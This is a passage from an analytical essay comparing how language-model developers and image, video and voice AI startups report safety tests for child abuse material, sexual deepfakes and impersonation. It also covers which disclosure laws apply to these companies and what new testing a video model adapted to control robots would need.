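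These testers aren't fully independent either. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement and had access for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR looked only at how the model might speed up AI research, and did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. METR disclosed all this at the top of its summary. Anthropic names METR and another outside evaluator near the start of its launch post for the model, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

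System cards also change after release, but some include a dated list of changes. OpenAI's list for GPT-6 Astra had six entries by the end of September. One corrects medical test scores that came from a faulty set-up, and another records that OpenAI removed a chart. A log for an earlier card by Anthropic (2026) records that the company corrected the summary, which had described one risk as "low" when the main text described it as "very low". To find changes in Black Forest Labs' model cards, readers have to compare the versions on Hugging Face.

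| | Anthropic and OpenAI cards | Documents from the four startups |
|---|---|---|
| Main harms tested | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, everyday misuse | CSAM and NCII; no published impersonation results |
| What they measure | Skill compared with experts; share of safe responses | Share of models with problems, or violation rates relative to other models |
| Threshold that changes a release | Published, though open to interpretation | None published |
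| Absolute misuse rate for a named model | Yes | No |
| Margins of error | For many results | None for misuse tests |
| Dated list of corrections | Yes, in some cards | None found |

### What the cards contain on child abuse and impersonation

Anthropic reports child safety results in the same form as its other tests. For single requests, 99.90 percent of Fable 5.1's responses were harmless without added instructions, and 99.98 percent were harmless on the consumer site. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually pushes the model towards something harmful, the model behaved appropriately in 84 percent of conversations without added instructions, with a margin of error of 6 points, and in all of them on the consumer site.

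The failures, at 16 percent, differ in kind from a generated abuse image. In some, the model gave specific details of grooming tactics to a user who presented an academic or protective purpose. Anthropic argues that books on preventing grooming contain the same information. Still, it advises businesses that build on the model to add safety instructions, and those that don't get a result closer to the 84 percent.

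Readers can also use the margin of error to roughly estimate the size of the test. If it is a 95 percent interval and the conversations were independent, a margin of 6 points around 84 percent implies about 140 conversations. They can't make this estimate for FLUX.2 dev or Stability AI's models.

Claude can produce only text, so it can't draw an abuse image or copy a voice. But it can write software, and Anthropic tested whether the model would help someone build or expand a system for generating or distributing CSAM and NCII. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor, but "a small number of responses provided some technical assistance" under limited conditions. This test covers the harm closest to an image company's business, and Anthropic, like the image companies, describes the result in words without giving a rate.

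OpenAI reports separate tests of how GPT-6 Astra treats users under 18, including whether it shows them inappropriate sexual content. The model did better than its predecessor in all six categories. These tests concern what the model might show young users, which is a separate problem from adults using a model to make sexual images of children.

Language-model system cards contain less about impersonation of a particular person than about large-scale deception. Anthropic has a new set of 16 scenarios about influence operations, with ten conversations for each. Some test whether the model will help a user create networks of invented citizens to post political messages. But a fraudster who wants to imitate the voice of a victim's relative needs a voice generator as well as a script.

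### OpenAI's documents for video and voice

Differences between a language model's documentation and an image generator's could come from the company or the medium, since both vary. OpenAI's documents for its own video and voice models help separate these two causes.

In September 2025, OpenAI published a system card for Sora 2, which generates video with sound. The card was far shorter than the one for GPT-6 Astra and mainly covered prohibited content, including sexual material, violence and misuse of a person's likeness. OpenAI ran adversarial prompts through the whole service, including its filters. The safeguards stopped 98.4 percent of attempts to make sexual videos using somebody's likeness and about 96 percent of attempts at other sexual content.

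A 1.6 percent failure rate for safeguards against sexual deepfakes means that someone who made ten independent attempts would have about a 15 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI published this rate along with a second figure for each category, the share of harmless requests that the safeguards correctly allowed.

OpenAI's card described filters and reporting for CSAM but gave no separate failure rate for sexual videos of minors, perhaps because testing for CSAM is legally risky. At launch, OpenAI also reduced the risk by not letting users upload pictures of realistic-looking people, a measure the card's percentages don't reflect. Users could still appear in videos through a feature that required their consent.

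A year earlier, in August 2024, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a model that could talk, described a rare fault in which the model answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI allowed only a few preset voices and used a classifier to catch any others. In English, the classifier caught every unauthorised voice in the company's tests, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct.

ElevenLabs has a harder job because it sells voice cloning and has to distinguish authorised clones from unauthorised ones. But it could publish the same two figures for its voice check.

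The kind of misuse test depends largely on the medium. OpenAI counts prohibited outputs when it tests a video model, but compares its language models with virologists. The medium doesn't explain whether a company publishes a figure, because Runway makes video and ElevenLabs makes speech, as OpenAI has done, and neither has published an absolute misuse rate for a model.

### Which companies the disclosure laws cover

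Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles the California law, takes effect in January 2027. All three focus on very large models.

| Rule | Training computation | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | About 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as a guide | No minimum | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data |
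| EU rules for models with systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup>, as a presumption | No minimum | Risk assessment, model evaluation, incident reports |
| California's SB 53, large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than $500 million | Published safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, large developers | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |

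The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. SB 53 also places lighter duties on developers that pass its computing threshold but not its revenue threshold.

Black Forest Labs, Runway, Stability AI and ElevenLabs don't appear to publish how much computation they use. A rule of thumb from language models allows a rough estimate for FLUX.2 dev, which has 32 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a small piece of the data). FLUX.2 dev quite likely passed the EU's guide figure of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which would take about half a trillion tokens. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> would take about 52 trillion tokens, and reaching 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in the American laws, would take about 520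 trillion, so those laws almost certainly don't cover it.

FLUX 3 may have used much more compute, because it was also trained on video. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026) attributes over 95 percent of FLUX 3's training compute to video prediction, but doesn't give the total.

Runway's revenue, at $200 million a year, is well below the American threshold. Only ElevenLabs might cross it soon. Its annual recurring revenue had reached $700 million by late November, but that figure is current sales projected over a full year, so its actual revenue for 2026 will be lower if sales grew during the year. It would also have to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which seems very unlikely for speech.

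Even if a startup met both tests, SB 53 wouldn't require it to report how often its model makes fake nudes. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not thousands of separate deepfakes of thousands of women.

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including AI-generated images, and since May 2026 it has required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK also makes it a crime to create intimate deepfakes. An EU directive requires member states to make sharing them a crime by June 2027.

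These laws punish offenders and help victims get images removed, but they don't require developers to test a model before release or publish the results. The duty to remove images applies mainly to sites where users share content, so it fits social networks better than companies that supply image models. Neither kind of law requires anyone to tell the public how easily a new image model can be used to make a fake nude from someone's photograph.

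### Other explanations for the gap

Disclosure laws don't fully explain why language-model developers publish so much. OpenAI and Anthropic were writing long system cards before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the law doesn't require them to publish child safety results. Both companies signed the Safety by Design principles, but so did Stability AI, so signing doesn't guarantee that a company will publish detailed results.

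A company with about 100 employees can't be expected to test as broadly as a larger one, for example by recruiting panels of virologists, or to write 49 pages on alignment. But Black Forest Labs has already paid for its tests, and adding the number of failures to a post would take minutes. Large companies can also disclose little, as Google did in its brief card for Gemini 3 Pro.

Legal exposure is a better explanation for silence about CSAM. Anthropic can ask a text model to discuss grooming without creating an abuse image, but an image company risks creating one if it runs the equivalent test. A victim's lawyer might also cite a published failure rate as proof that the company knew about the problem. OpenAI took that risk with Sora 2, but a startup with less money for lawyers may reasonably be more nervous. However, a company that claims "high resilience" without publishing its figures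 could look worse in court if those figures were poor.

Outside readers probably make a difference as well. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a research centre for AI security, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. Mowshowitz reviews new cards section by section within days. A language-model developer that drops a test can therefore expect somebody to notice. Several facts disappeared from the FLUX.2 cards over a few months, with little sign that anyone noticed.

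### Whether the difference is justified

In the startups' defense, safety documents should cover the harms a product can cause. An image generator is unlikely to help anyone make a virus, so a chapter on biological weapons in the FLUX.2 card would be of little use. Black Forest Labs is right to test for CSAM and NCII, and its list of attacks on uploaded photographs is more relevant to victims than most of Anthropic's 210-page system card.

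This justifies the choice of subjects but not the missing numbers. Developers have to estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse of a language model from exercises and quizzes. Sexual deepfakes are already common, and testers can see directly whether an image model produces them. This kind of misuse should be easier to measure, yet the published measurements are much weaker. Anthropic gives a margin of error for its virology scores, while Black Forest Labs doesn't publish its score.

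This criticism also applies to language-model developers. Two pages on child safety is a small share of a 210-page card, and Anthropic doesn't report a rate for building NCII systems, which would be useful to know. Their cards are a good example of how to report a test, but are less useful for deciding which tests an image company needs.

Testing only for familiar harms is also risky, because a company that has always made image models may give one a new ability that its usual tests don't cover.

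### FLUX 3 and robots

Black Forest Labs gave an early version of FLUX 3 to mimic, a robotics company. Together they built FLUX-mimic, which controls robots, and by July 2026 the robots had been tested and put into use at the carmaker Audi. Black Forest Labs now also lists a model called FLUX 3 Action on its website. Runway did something similar in November with its robot-control model.

The technical step from generating video to controlling machines was fairly small. To predict a realistic video, FLUX 3 has to learn something about how objects move and what happens when they touch. FLUX-mimic feeds FLUX 3's internal representation of a scene to a small additional network, which turns it into movements. Black Forest Labs therefore argues that making content and controlling machines are two uses of one model.

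If the company's models are used to control robots as well as generate images, its safety tests need to cover both uses. Cinder tested whether people could get prohibited images from FLUX.2. Those tests can't show whether a robot will stop when a worker's hand gets in the way, or how it will respond to a dangerous instruction. Such failures could injure people even if the model produces no image.

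Industrial robots already come under machinery safety rules, and Audi has a strong reason to check equipment on its own production line. A factory can also fence off a robot or limit its speed and force. These controls may be enough at one plant, but they would be less reassuring if Black Forest Labs released a robot model as open weights, because hobbyists and small firms might run it on machines with fewer protections.

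FLUX-mimic needs tests for ordinary accidents and misuse, which are covered neither by tests for fake nudes nor by the catastrophic-risk tests in language-model cards. Anthropic does name robotics as a field in which AI that automated research could upset the global balance of power, but its concern there is AI doing the work of top research teams, not a robot arm handling car parts.

Teaching a model to act could also affect its existing safeguards. In a large training run, Black Forest Labs taught FLUX 3 to predict actions as well as video. People's ratings of its videos initially fell by up to 10 percent, then recovered after 3,500 training steps. The company plotted these changes relative to the earlier quality, much as it reported FLUX.2's violation rates relative to another model.

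It could use the same checkpoints to test for misuse. Further training can weaken the effects of a model's safety training, and a return to full video quality doesn't prove that the safeguards have recovered too. Running a fixed set of prompts for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) before the change, when video quality is lowest, and after 3,500 steps would show whether the safeguards had recovered.

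### What the executives want from governments

Robin Rombach, the chief executive of Black Forest Labs, told G7 leaders in June that governments should contribute, "from safety tools to evaluation standards to targeted regulation". In the same speech, he welcomed American, European and British efforts against sexual deepfakes and warned against a climate of fear around open technology.

Shared evaluation standards would benefit Black Forest Labs if its models are as safe as it claims. The company could show that its models are safer than its rivals' on a test it did not help design. Such a test would probably also produce the absolute rates that the company has not yet published.

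In October, the Malayalam-language news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that Mati Staniszewski, the head of ElevenLabs, thinks AI needs safety testing rather than regulation, and that he thinks companies should pause or slow a technology's deployment if they find it unsafe.

That proposal depends on companies deciding beforehand what counts as unsafe. For a voice model, they could set a maximum share of volunteers whose voices a stranger manages to clone without permission. ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 a few weeks before Staniszewski's remarks, and hasn't published what test result would have led it to delay the release.
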